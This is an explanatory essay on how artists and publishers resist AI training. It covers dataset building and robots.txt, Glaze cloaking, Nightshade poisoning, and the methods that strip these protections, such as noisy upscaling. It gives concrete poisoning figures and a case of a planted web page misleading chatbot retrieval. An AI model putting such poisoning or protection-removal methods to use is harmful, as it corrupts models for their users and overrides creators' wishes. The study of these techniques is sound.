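# How data owners resist AI training, and what it means for the legitimacy of AI development

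## How models are trained on public data, and where data owners can intervene

Since the early 2020s, illustrators, writers, news publishers, programmers and website operators have tried to keep their work out of the datasets companies use to build AI models, or to make the work harder or riskier to use there. They block the programs that copy web pages, post notices refusing permission, alter image files so that software misreads them, plant misleading material and go to court. A data owner here means any person or organization with a legal or moral claim over works or personal data that a developer uses in training. The term leaves open whether the claim amounts to property.

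The dispute arises from how developers build models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training program adjusts until the model reproduces the patterns in a collection of examples. The public web is the cheapest large collection, and developers took most of it without asking. AI development is illegitimate if it exercises power over people without the right to do so or without their acceptance. Whether taking data this way makes it illegitimate depends partly on what happens to a work between its publication and the finished model, and on when its owner can still intervene.

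### From web page to dataset

Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing on her website and a newspaper publishes an article online. A crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, will eventually reach both. The crawler may belong to an AI company or to another organisation, such as Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of around 3 billion pages about once a month. Many developers start from those snapshots instead of crawling the web themselves.

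The illustrator's drawing may go into an image dataset. To build *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl for images with alt-text, the written description that screen-reader software reads aloud to blind visitors. An illustrator who describes her drawings for blind readers therefore also supplies training captions. The researchers used software to check whether each picture matched its text and discarded about 90% of some 50 billion images, which left just under 6 billion pairs. They released only web addresses, captions and scores, so anyone who trains on the list has to fetch the drawing from the illustrator's site again. They recommended the data for academic research only. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, trained it on parts of the collection.

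Trainers now filter much more heavily. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) started with 2.9 billion image–text pairs, most of them from LAION, and kept 103.8 million. Each image must measure at least 512 by 512 pixels and earn a passing score from a program that rates attractiveness. Software then drops sexual content and merges near-copies of the same picture. A blocklist removes 2.4 million images from stock-photo sites and similar sources, and detectors remove another 3.4 million that probably carry watermarks. About one in 45 of LAION's 2.1 billion English-language images remained. Illustrators who posted small or visibly watermarked pictures would probably have kept them out of MONET, but only by luck, because the filters have little to do with consent. Another trainer could set the filters differently, and Aubin and colleagues disclaim any legal clearance.

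The MONET team also replaced the illustrator's words with new captions written by four models, which took most of the project's 175,000 hours of processor time. One textbook diagram came with a single line naming roots, stems and leaves, while its new captions spend paragraphs describing the taproot, the pink flower and the brown soil. This step defeats sabotage that relies on a false caption from the owner, but sabotage that makes the captioning model misread the picture might still work.

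Commercial developers publish less than MONET, an open project, but the methods they describe look similar. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, finds that developers of industrial image models filter their data heavily. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports cutting roughly 10 billion raw pairs to 1.3 billion. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) describes filtering, the removal of AI-generated images, and a mix of original and machine-written captions.

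For the newspaper article, the fullest account comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released its language models along with their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Filtering by length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.7 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. If forty local papers ran the same agency story under different headers, this process was meant to keep only the most recently crawled version. Software then sorted the pages by topic and scored their quality. The team discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times, so a well-written article could appear several times in the training data.

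Many models are trained on data from the same crawl. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on language models small enough to run on a phone, lists three source datasets that all derive from Common Crawl, including Olmo 3's. An owner who blocks Common Crawl today keeps her pages out of its new snapshots and therefore out of any dataset's text drawn from them, but she cannot take back the copies that developers downloaded years ago.

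### What a model learns from the examples

Pretraining, the long first stage, uses nearly all of this data. For a language model, the training program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model assign a probability to every possible next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. The larger Olmo 3 model processed 5.5 trillion tokens this way. A thousand-token article is one part in 5.5 billion of that, and leaving it out would almost certainly make no measurable difference.

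To train an image generator, a program adds random noise to each picture and adjusts the model to better predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. After training on enough captioned pictures, the model can start from pure noise and a caption and remove noise step by step until a new picture appears. The model doesn't store the training pictures as files, but it can memorise a picture that occurs many times in the data, which is one reason developers look for duplicates.

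Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training, done after pretraining, on a small dataset. Someone who wants to imitate one illustrator's work can fine-tune a trained image generator on a few dozen of her pictures. With so few files, each one noticeably affects the result, so a single owner has far more influence over fine-tuning than over pretraining.

Both kinds of model turn whatever they receive into a long list of numbers. The feature space is this internal representation, in which similar items lie close together; Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* likens it to a map. LAION's matching test used such a space. CLIP, an OpenAI model, turned each picture into a list $u$ and its text into a list $v$, and the team computed their cosine similarity:

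$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28. The MONET team used a different model and a threshold of 0.75 to recognise cropped, mirrored or recoloured copies of the same picture. These scores may not match what a person sees. Tools that alter images rely on perturbations, which are small, coordinated changes to many pixels that can move a drawing a long way in feature space while it looks almost the same on a screen.

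### Training and retrieval

Many reports of people "poisoning" a chatbot involve retrieval rather than training. In retrieval, a chatbot fetches web pages when a user asks a question and answers from them, without changing the model's parameters. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim.

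Pretraining is slower than that. Olmo 3's web data ended in December 2024, its pretraining ran for about 47 days, and the models came out late in 2025. Germain's trick also depended on search ranking. A Business Insider reporter tried to take his title with a page of her own, and Germain thinks she failed mainly because other pages had by then repeated his claim. The effect should fade if those pages disappeared, whereas a false pattern in a model's parameters stays until the developer trains the model again.

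Site owners may want to keep their pages out of AI training but still have them appear in AI search results. OpenAI uses separate bots for these purposes: GPTBot collects training material, and OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for search results. A site can disallow GPTBot in its robots.txt file and still allow OAI-SearchBot. A third bot, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages to answer users' questions. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts the request.

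Other operators use one crawler for several purposes, so an owner who blocks it to avoid training may also lose search visitors. TechnologyChecker's *AI Adoption Trends Q3 2026* attributes 47.6% of AI crawlers' requests in that quarter to training and 38.9% to mixed purposes. These shares depend heavily on how each source labels the crawlers. Cloudflare, which supplies the underlying data, put training at nearly 80% in July 2025, while TechnologyChecker gives 40.8% for the third quarter of 2025.

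### Where an owner can act

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective tools for images, says the owner's basic disadvantage is that she controls a file only until she releases it, after which model trainers control what happens. This is mostly true, but some datasets, such as LAION's, are lists of web addresses, so an owner who deletes or replaces the file at an address changes what later trainers download.

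The simplest way for data owners to intervene is to refuse access with a log-in, a paywall or a server rule that blocks crawlers. A server rule requires the owner to recognise the crawler, which is easy when the operator publishes the crawler's name and network addresses, as OpenAI does, and hard when the crawler poses as an ordinary browser. A developer who is refused access can still take the same work from an archive or a site that reposted it. Refusing access also drives away readers, a serious loss for an illustrator who finds clients through her website.

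A site owner can instead ask named crawlers to leave pages alone, usually through a public text file called robots.txt. This works only if the owner knows the crawlers' names and the trainer chooses to comply. Ettinger and colleagues complied when they gathered 238 million academic PDFs with their own crawler. But their ordinary web text came from Common Crawl, so a site that named only their crawler would have withheld its PDFs but not its web pages. An illustrator who posts on someone else's platform does not control that platform's robots.txt.

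Altering the work before release leaves it public. Zhang and colleagues state the aim as two conditions on the original $x$ and the altered version $\tilde{x}$:

$$d(x,\tilde{x})\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad F(g(\tilde{x}))\neq y$$

The difference $d$ must stay within a small budget $\epsilon$ so that people still see the drawing. The unwanted system $F$ must fail to produce its intended result $y$, even after the trainer has applied some processing $g$ to the file. Glaze, which disguises an artist's style, is one such tool. The owner usually knows neither $F$ nor $g$, so she computes the perturbation against a model she can access and hopes it also works against $F$. The trainer acts after she releases the file, so he can compress it, purify it (strip out the perturbation), and take his time studying the tool, while she cannot revise copies already in circulation. The survey finds that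 most of these protections have been tested only against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all.

Data owners can go further with data poisoning, which contaminates the dataset so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. The best-known tool for images is Nightshade, which teaches image models false associations. A poisoner needs to know what the trainer's filters let through. Olmo 3's filters kept English text of ordinary length that didn't duplicate another page and ranked above the bottom 40% for quality. The trainer can respond by tightening the filters, writing new captions for images or blocklisting the owner's site, which would suit an owner whose goal was to be excluded from training.

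Data owners usually sue after training, when technical steps can no longer help. The owner must show that the developer used her work, which is much harder when the dataset is secret than when its contents are publicly listed. EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. A developer can pay or contest the claim. In the United States, the usual defence is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

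### Who the owners are and what they want

Mignon Zakuga illustrates book covers and makes art for video games. She told Scientific American that would-be clients had left her waiting list and used AI-generated images instead, often ones that resembled her style. An illustrator in her position wants first to keep her work out of training data, and she puts up with hours of processing per image to do so.

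Authors and news publishers more often argue about money. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, summarizes the publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft as unlicensed copying that yields products competing with their own work. The companies answer that models learn from works and do not reproduce them. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that robust markets for training licences already exist. The Alliance is an advocate, but its argument shows that owners with licences to sell do not want training to stop. Ben Zhao, one of the computer scientists behind Glaze and Nightshade, similarly hopes that poisoned images will make unlicensed scraping expensive enough for companies to buy rights instead.

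Programmers and platform users have less power to intervene. The platform controls the server and the robots.txt file, and often any licence deal. Olmo 3's training data includes public code from GitHub and 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer material that the team generated from Reddit posts. MONET contains 11 million Flickr photographs from a collection whose licence allows reuse as long as the creator is credited. People who shared work on those terms can ask only for credit, and generated pictures don't include it.

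Some opponents want AI development itself to stop. Paying them or excluding their work from training would not satisfy them, so a developer cannot reach an agreement with them as it can with a publisher. Poisoning is the only technical means that serves their purpose.

### Chronology, 2021 to 2026

- 2021: Researchers publish LowKey, which alters face photographs to mislead recognition services.
- 2022: Artists begin writing to Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng at the University of Chicago to ask for protection from image generators.
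- October 2022: The paper on LAION-5B appears.
- Early 2023: Artists sue Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, and the photo agency Getty Images brings its own suit.
- March 2023: The Chicago group releases Glaze.
- September 2023: The Authors Guild sues OpenAI.
- December 2023: The New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft.
- January 2024: The Chicago group releases Nightshade.
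- 2024: The EU adopts the AI Act, with duties to summarise training content and honour machine-readable copyright reservations.
- April 2025: A US judicial panel sends a dozen similar cases against OpenAI to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan.
- June 2025: Federal judges in California rule on fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, decisions that OpenAI and Microsoft now cite.
- February 2026: Germain's hot-dog page misleads ChatGPT and Google through retrieval.
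- August 2026: New AI suits reach US courts, mostly from music publishers, according to Kim (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026*.
- September 2026: The parties ask Judge Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial.
- 6 November 2026: Stein approves the filing of 56 outside briefs.
- November 2026: Owners file eight new AI copyright suits in the month, by the count of Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

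## Glaze: hiding an artist's style from image models

Strangers copy an illustrator's style mainly through fine-tuning. A mimic trains a public image generator on samples of her work, with her name in every caption, then prompts the model with her name to get new pictures in her style. This step may be unnecessary for a very famous painter, because the pretraining data already includes many of his pictures. For everyone else, *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning can take as few as 20 pictures and under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user copied the American illustrator Hollie Mengert's style this way and gave the model away online.

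Individuals as well as AI companies can mimic an artist's style. One person mimicked Mengert's by fine-tuning a publicly released model. Glaze, a free program that Shan's group at the University of Chicago released in March 2023, tries to disrupt this kind of fine-tuning. It can't undo pretraining, and the Glaze Project warns that it does little or nothing to protect styles that base models have already learned, such as Van Gogh's or those of popular anime games.

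### How Glaze computes a cloak

A cloak is a perturbation that makes a model represent a picture as if it were in another style. In the project's example, a cloaked charcoal portrait still looks like a realistic charcoal portrait to a person, but in a model's feature space it lies near modern abstract painting. After fine-tuning on enough cloaked pictures, a model prompted for the charcoal artist's style produces a different style.

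Shifting only an artwork's style in feature space is difficult. Tools for hiding faces, such as LowKey and the Chicago group's earlier Fawkes, shift all of an image's features. That can work against recognition software, whose features mainly encode identity. An image generator's features also encode objects, positions and colours, because it has to rebuild pictures from them. A cloak that shifts all of these reaches its limit on visible change before the style has moved far. When Shan and colleagues tried Fawkes and LowKey on art, both did badly even with highly visible changes. Nobody has a formula for "style" that would solve this, since style probably depends more on colour in Impressionism and more on shape in Cubism.

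Glaze uses style transfer to get around the problem. This existing technique repaints a picture in a different style while keeping its subject and layout. To choose a target style, the program first averages the feature-space positions of the artist's works and does the same for each of a large set of known styles (1,119 in the tests). It then picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance from the artist's style. A nearer target might make no visible difference, since few people would notice if imitations of an Impressionist came out Fauvist. A much farther one would need a more visible cloak.

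The program then makes a repainted copy of each picture and searches for a small change to the original that brings its features as close as possible to the copy's:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_x|<p$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $\delta_x$ is the cloak, so $x+\delta_x$ is the file the artist posts. $T$ is the target style, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the repainted copy, which she never publishes. $\Phi$ is a feature extractor, the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and Dist is the distance between two such lists. The budget $p$ caps the visible change $|\delta_x|$. Because the original and the repainted copy show the same thing in the same layout, most of the distance between them comes from style, so the search mainly changes style.

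In practice the program replaces the hard cap with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \lVert \Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta_x)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta_x)-p,\ 0\big)$$

LPIPS is a standard estimate of how different two pictures look to people. The second term is zero while LPIPS stays below $p$, and above $p$ it grows at a rate set by $\alpha$. The program adjusts the cloak 500 times to lower the total.

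A cloak can work without moving an image's features all the way to the target style. A small shift often doesn't change which name a face recogniser returns, but a generator's output varies continuously, so a small shift produces a blend. A realist portrait might come out with Van Gogh's thick strokes, which is no use to someone who wanted the realist's style. The cloak barely changes the features that represent the picture's subject. Shan and colleagues found that captioning software still described cloaked pictures correctly, but attempts to imitate the style from those pictures failed, so writing new captions does not remove the cloak's effect.

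### What artists made of it

To test Glaze, Shan and colleagues imitated artists' styles themselves, using 26 to 34 unpublished pieces from each of four working artists and 30 works by each of 195 historical painters. For each artist, they fine-tuned a model, usually Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 80% of the pieces and prompted it with captions of the rest. They then surveyed artists, showing them four originals beside four imitations and asking them to rate how well the protection had worked on a five-point scale. The main survey had 1,156 participants, 151 of whom answered a longer follow-up. The figures below are the share who chose "successful" or "very successful".

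| Test (Stable Diffusion unless noted) | Artists who judged the protection successful |
|---|---|
| No cloak, working artists | 4.6% |
| Cloak with $p=0.05$, working artists | 94.3% |
| Cloak with $p=0.05$, historical painters | 93.3% |
| Commercial mimicry service, working artists | 92.5% |
| Mimic's feature extractor differs from the artist's | over 90.2% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's pictures cloaked | 87.2% |
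| Mimic adds noise or compression before fine-tuning | over 87.4% |
| The same, with clean-up of the generated pictures | over 85.3% |

The participants came through artists' professional networks and had good reason to want the tool to work. They didn't approve everything, since the figure for unprotected work was only 4.6%. A bigger reservation is that they also counted a garbled imitation as successful protection. That is fair, because few people would want a garbled imitation, but any countermeasure that ruins the picture then counts as a success for Glaze.

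Cloaks leave visible traces, usually a faint texture. At $p=0.05$, more than 92% of the artists were willing to post the cloaked version. At $p=0.2$, where anyone can see the changes, nearly a third were still willing, and several said that losing their style would be worse. Most participants already posted watermarked or low-resolution images. The success rate in this test was only slightly higher at $p=0.2$, at 96.1% compared with 93.3%.

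Glaze took an average of 1.2 minutes to compute one cloak with a good graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Version 2 cut the time on some older cards from four minutes to two, according to VentureBeat. But few artists own a powerful machine, and many work mainly on phones or tablets. So since August 2023 the Chicago group has run WebGlaze, a free, invitation-only web version, on rented Amazon servers. Research grants pay for it, so artists without the hardware depend on a university lab's funding.

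Most of the artists surveyed objected to companies taking work without permission or payment, not only to AI art itself. One wrote that if developers asked and paid, "I would have no problem." For artists who share this view, Glaze is a temporary measure until developers ask permission.

### Cleaning the picture before training

In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that a mimic could undo most of this protection with public tools. They tested Glaze alongside Mist, which disrupts how a generator learns to remove noise, and Anti-DreamBooth, which protects photographs of people. Of their four attacks, "noisy upscaling" worked best. The mimic adds random noise to a protected picture, then runs it through an upscaler, a model that fills in missing detail. The upscaler removes the cloak by replacing many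 of the picture's pixels with ones it generates.

Shan and colleagues had also tried noise and an upscaler, but they ran the upscaler on the pictures that came out of the fine-tuned model, which had already learned the wrong style. Hönig and colleagues cleaned the training pictures before fine-tuning. They also found that Glaze depended on the details of the fine-tuning script, and that a different off-the-shelf script weakened it even without any cleaning.

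Their user study compared pairs of imitations, one from a model trained on unprotected art and the other from a model trained on protected art with a countermeasure. The success rate is how often people preferred the second, so 50% means the protection made no difference that viewers could detect. Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools, close enough to 50% that it must have removed most of the protection. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which came from artists judging whether protection worked rather than viewers choosing between two imitations.

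The Glaze Project confirmed that the upscaling method had a significant effect on Glaze version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It objected that upscaling removes the artist's own detail along with the cloak, which matters most for faces, textured work and high-contrast images. However, the project first tested its own copy of the method, and the code that Hönig and colleagues later shared produced better pictures. The project also accepted that smooth, flat-coloured styles are more vulnerable. Glaze therefore serves cartoon and anime artists poorly, because cloaks are more visible on their work, are easier to remove, and often protect a style the base model already knows.

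Version 2.1 added what the project called short-term tweaks against noisy upscaling. The project illustrated the improvement with sample images, which don't show how often the new version works. The Glaze Project announced version 2.2 in *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. This version adds support for newer Nvidia graphics cards on Windows, and the announcement mentions no new defence.

Cloaks are also easier to recognise than their faintness suggests. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) examines how a detection model represents images protected with Glaze and Nightshade. Unlike random noise, the changes have low entropy, meaning they are regular and predictable, and they follow the main lines of the picture underneath. They do so because Glaze's search pushes features in a chosen direction and leaves the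 content in place. Software can learn this regular pattern, and tools such as LightShed use it to find a cloak and subtract it. Applying a second protection made the images easier to detect.

An artist can benefit if a trainer detects Glaze on her pictures and discards them. But a mimic who wants her style in particular will try to remove the Glaze or look for older pictures without it.

### Later tools and the 2026 tests

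Since 2023 researchers have mostly tried to make cloaks more precise and produce them with less computation. FastProtect reduces computation by preparing perturbations in advance and adapting them to each picture, according to *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026). StyleProtect (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) targets some of the generator's cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt steer the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these layers. Tang and colleagues prompted it with combinations of five everyday objects and 30 artists' names, then chose the four layers whose response to the artist most exceeded their response to the object. StyleProtect fine-tunes only those layers on the artist's work while adjusting the perturbation to make that training fail. In the team's own experiments, it outperformed earlier tools.

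In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026), Kang, Park and colleagues compared six tools, including StyleProtect but not Glaze, on 300 artworks. They protected each artwork, fine-tuned a model on it alone, and scored how far the imitation fell short. Five raters set the passing score for protection at the point where about half of the generated images had lost the style or were too distorted to use.

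When every picture was protected with the same tool at the same strength, and the average visible change was moderate, about 18% of the artworks fell below the threshold on a standard measure of style similarity. Among the quarter that were hardest to protect, nearly half did. Pictures that were poorly protected by one tool tended to be poorly protected by the others, so switching tools doesn't help much. When the mimic first applied noisy upscaling, only about half of the artworks met the threshold, even though Kang and colleagues had set the protection to its maximum strength.

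For 90% of artworks to pass the protection threshold with a single setting, even when the mimic did no cleaning, the visible change had to average 0.225 LPIPS. Shan and colleagues had settled on 0.05, and most artists in their survey rejected 0.2. The two teams may have computed the score differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reliable protection is more visible than most artists will accept. Kang and colleagues offer a partial remedy called PATINA, which applies a short trial cloak to a picture, predicts how every tool and strength would perform, and recommends the weakest that should pass. This roughly halved the visible change needed. PATINA also warns the artist when nothing is likely to work. When the mimic used noisy upscaling, it gave that warning for 48% of the pictures, but a third of those passed anyway.

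*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) suggests that mimics have an even easier way around such protection. It reports that an ordinary image-to-image model, given a short text prompt to remove the noise, strips many kinds of protection more effectively than purpose-built attacks.

The November 2026 study mostly used Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model Shan and colleagues had used almost four years earlier, with checks on two related models. Kang and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for tools designed for newer generators such as Flux and Qwen-Image, which have a different architecture. Artists have little evidence of how well a cloak works against the models people use today.

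### The artist moves first

New versions of Glaze can counter particular attacks, but the artist still has to act before the trainer does. The alteration therefore has to work against every future model, while the trainer needs only one model that resists it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) made this point about face photographs two years before Glaze.

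A test of the photo-altering tools Fawkes and LowKey used photographs of 530 celebrities. A standard recognition model misidentified protected people 55 to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. A trainer could remove this protection immediately by running the same public tool on other people's photos and teaching a model to match altered faces with unaltered ones. Protected users were no harder for that model to recognise than anyone else.

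The trainer could also wait for a better recognition model. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and by March 2021 a model called MagFace was available that it didn't fool. The group behind Fawkes released a stronger version that April, but it didn't fool MagFace either. Updating also did little for people who had already used the old version. Even a model that the new version could fool when used alone misidentified a person only 6% of the time when half of their photos carried the old alteration and half the new one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, since a better tool can't protect photos already collected, and that people should press for legislation.

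Art is a little easier to protect than faces. A single unprotected photo can be enough to break a face cloak, but artists still rated Glaze successful 87.2% of the time when three-quarters of the pictures were unprotected. Training a model on cloaked examples to overcome the protection also worked less well against Glaze, because the training spoiled the generated pictures. Styles also change faster than faces. More than 81% of the surveyed artists said theirs had changed over their careers, and half of those worried less about the theft of an old style.

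None of this protects an established artist whose mature style is already widely available online. A mimic can train only on work from before March 2023. The Glaze Project says that artists will "re-glaze" their images as attacks appear, but this helps only against people who download the images afterwards. Shan and colleagues said from the start that Glaze would not be future-proof. They wanted it to protect artists until law and regulation caught up.

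### Whether raising the cost is enough

The Glaze Project's main defence is that security tools don't have to be perfect. Spam filters and virus scanners fail regularly, but people are still better off with them. By the same reasoning, a cloak is useful if it makes mimicry too much trouble for many of the people who would try it.

The comparison with spam filters is weaker than it looks, because a spam filter only has to catch new spam, while a better version of Glaze can't protect images that people have already downloaded. The burden also falls more heavily on artists. They spend time and lose some image quality on every picture they cloak, and again with each new version. Once one person works out how to remove the cloak, everyone else can run the published script. If an ordinary image editor and a sentence of instructions will do, a mimic needs only a few extra minutes.

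The argument does hold against careless copying. A hobbyist who doesn't know the pictures are cloaked will probably get a bad model and may give up. Textured work loses some of its character when the cloak is cleaned off, and half of the artworks in Kang and colleagues' test survived noisy upscaling well enough to pass. A cloak would be even more useful if removing it were illegal.

No one knows how many mimics give up. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring protections by how much extra data, computing and effort a trainer needs to get a usable model despite them. That would test the Glaze Project's claim directly. They also find little evidence on protective tools from outside controlled benchmarks.

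Whether a tool that may fail is worse than none remains in dispute. Hönig and colleagues, like Radiya-Dixit and colleagues before them, warn of a false sense of security, but the answer depends on what the artist would have done without the tool. Of the surveyed artists who post online, 53% expected to take work down or post less, or had already done so. If Glaze persuades one of them to keep posting and the cloak later fails, her style can be copied from work she would otherwise have withheld. But 55% of that group thought that withdrawing would significantly hurt their careers. An illustrator who has to show her work to find clients is exposed to copying with or without Glaze. Even a cloak that stops only the less determined mimics gives her some protection, in exchange for some processing time and a slight texture on her pictures.

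## Nightshade: teaching image models false associations

Glaze leaves a company free to train on the work of everyone who doesn't use it. Ben Zhao's group at Chicago soon saw that protecting artists one at a time would not stop scraping without consent, according to a Chicago Magazine profile quoted by Longreads. In January 2024 the group released a second free tool, Nightshade. While Glaze tries to spoil a model that somebody fine-tunes on one artist's pictures, Nightshade tries to spoil a concept, such as "dog" or "fantasy art", for everyone who uses the model. Using Nightshade alone does little to hide an artist's own style, but it adds to the threat against any developer who trains on pictures without permission.

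### Why a few thousand pictures might matter

Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed bad examples amounting to almost 20% of the training set, which for an image generator would mean over a hundred million pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued in *Nightshade* that the number needed depends instead on how many training pictures relate to the targeted concept. A model learns what a dog looks like mostly from pictures with dogs in their captions, so someone trying to corrupt "dog" has to counteract only those pictures.

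They call the shortage of such pictures concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION with about 600 million captioned images, they counted 22,833 concepts, meaning nouns that occur in the captions. More than 92% of these each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images. In their tests, an attack generally succeeded once the poisoned pictures amounted to about 2% of the clean ones related to the concept. For a concept at the 0.04% mark, that gives:

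$$600{,}000{,}000\times 0.0004=240{,}000 \qquad\qquad 240{,}000\times 0.02=4{,}800$$

So 4,800 pictures, or 0.0008% of the dataset, might be enough to take over the concept. The true number is probably higher, because a model also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy" or "husky", and the 2% applies to those as well. The number also depends on the size of the dataset. With the same proportions, taking over the concept would require about 47,000 poisoned pictures in all of LAION-5B, but only about 830 in the much smaller MONET. Heavy filtering makes it harder to get a poisoned picture into a dataset, but it also shrinks the dataset, so each one that gets in has more effect.

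*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that even smaller amounts can work against a narrower target, in this case CLIP-type models, which match pictures with text. The researchers looked for domains that hosted LAION images and could be bought for $1,000 in total. They simulated the purchase by replacing the images in their own copy of the dataset and keeping the captions. With 1,000 poisoned images out of some 400 million, the trained model mislabelled a chosen picture 60% of the time. Changing how a model labels one picture is much easier than changing what it draws whenever someone types "dog".

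### How Nightshade makes a poisoned picture

The crude way to poison a model's concept of "dog" is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This works with enough pictures, but people can spot the mismatch at once, as can software that compares pictures with captions. Nightshade keeps the caption accurate and alters the picture so that the model processes it as something else.

In their experiments, Shan and colleagues first collected real photographs with captions that a text model placed very close to the concept "dog", so that training on these captions would affect that concept as strongly as possible. They then used an image generator to produce "anchor images" of the concept they wanted to substitute, such as "cat". Generated cats tend to be typical and resemble one another, so every poisoned picture pushes the model's parameters in much the same direction. Real photographs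 of cats vary more, so their effects would partly cancel out.

The last step applies Glaze's optimisation to the dog photograph, with an anchor image in place of the repainted copy. The anchor has a different subject, so the optimisation changes what the picture seems to show a model, not just its style. A person still sees a dog, but the model trains on the word "dog" paired with a cat's features.

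Shan and colleagues let Nightshade visibly change each picture by up to 0.07 LPIPS, a little more than Glaze's usual 0.05. Processing a picture took about a minute and a half on a graphics card. When Nightshade was released, its developers warned that the changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds (MediaNama, 2024). Cartoonists and anime artists therefore get the worst results from both tools.

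### What the experiments found

The team trained one image generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They also continued training three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd, each on 100,000 clean pictures plus the poisoned ones. They attacked 121 concepts, made up of 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. To measure success, they used both CLIP and human reviewers to check whether the poisoned models' pictures showed the wrong concept.

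The attack on SDXL succeeded 85% of the time with 100 poisoned images. It also damaged untargeted concepts, an effect the team calls bleed-through. A model poisoned on "fantasy art" did badly when prompted for a dragon or for a painting by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. The effect on SDXL weakened with distance from the poisoned concept in feature space, as the table shows.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
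|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Bleed-through makes the damage harder to contain, since a developer who blocks the word "dog" still has a problem with "puppy". It also lets artists who poison different but related subjects reinforce one another. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 500 separate concepts in SDXL, the whole model got worse. Its score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.21, just above the 0.20 that random noise scores.

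The poisoner doesn't need to know which model the trainer uses. Poison computed with one of the four models still worked more than 70% of the time on the others.

These results are better evidence about updating a model than about pretraining one. A set of 100,000 pictures contains about 40 of a concept that occurs at a rate of 0.04%, so 100 poisoned pictures would outnumber the new clean ones by more than two to one. SDXL had already been trained on many clean examples, which makes its failure more striking, but a developer who updates a model on a small batch of scraped pictures is taking an unusual risk. The model trained from scratch is a better guide to pretraining, but its dataset was 600 times smaller than LAION-Aesthetic. Applying its results to a commercial model requires assuming that the 2% rule holds at a scale where nobody has published a test of it.

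Shan and colleagues also tried several filters a trainer might use. One discards pictures on which an existing model makes unusually large errors. It missed too much of the poison, because ordinary web pictures are so varied that many also produce large errors. Another compares each picture with its caption, as LAION's builders did. It worked well on pictures of cats captioned as dogs, but much less well on Nightshade, whose captions are accurate.

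Writing new captions, as the MONET team did, didn't help much either. A captioning model usually labeled a poisoned image of a dog "dog", which restored the pairing the poisoner wanted. The attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points.

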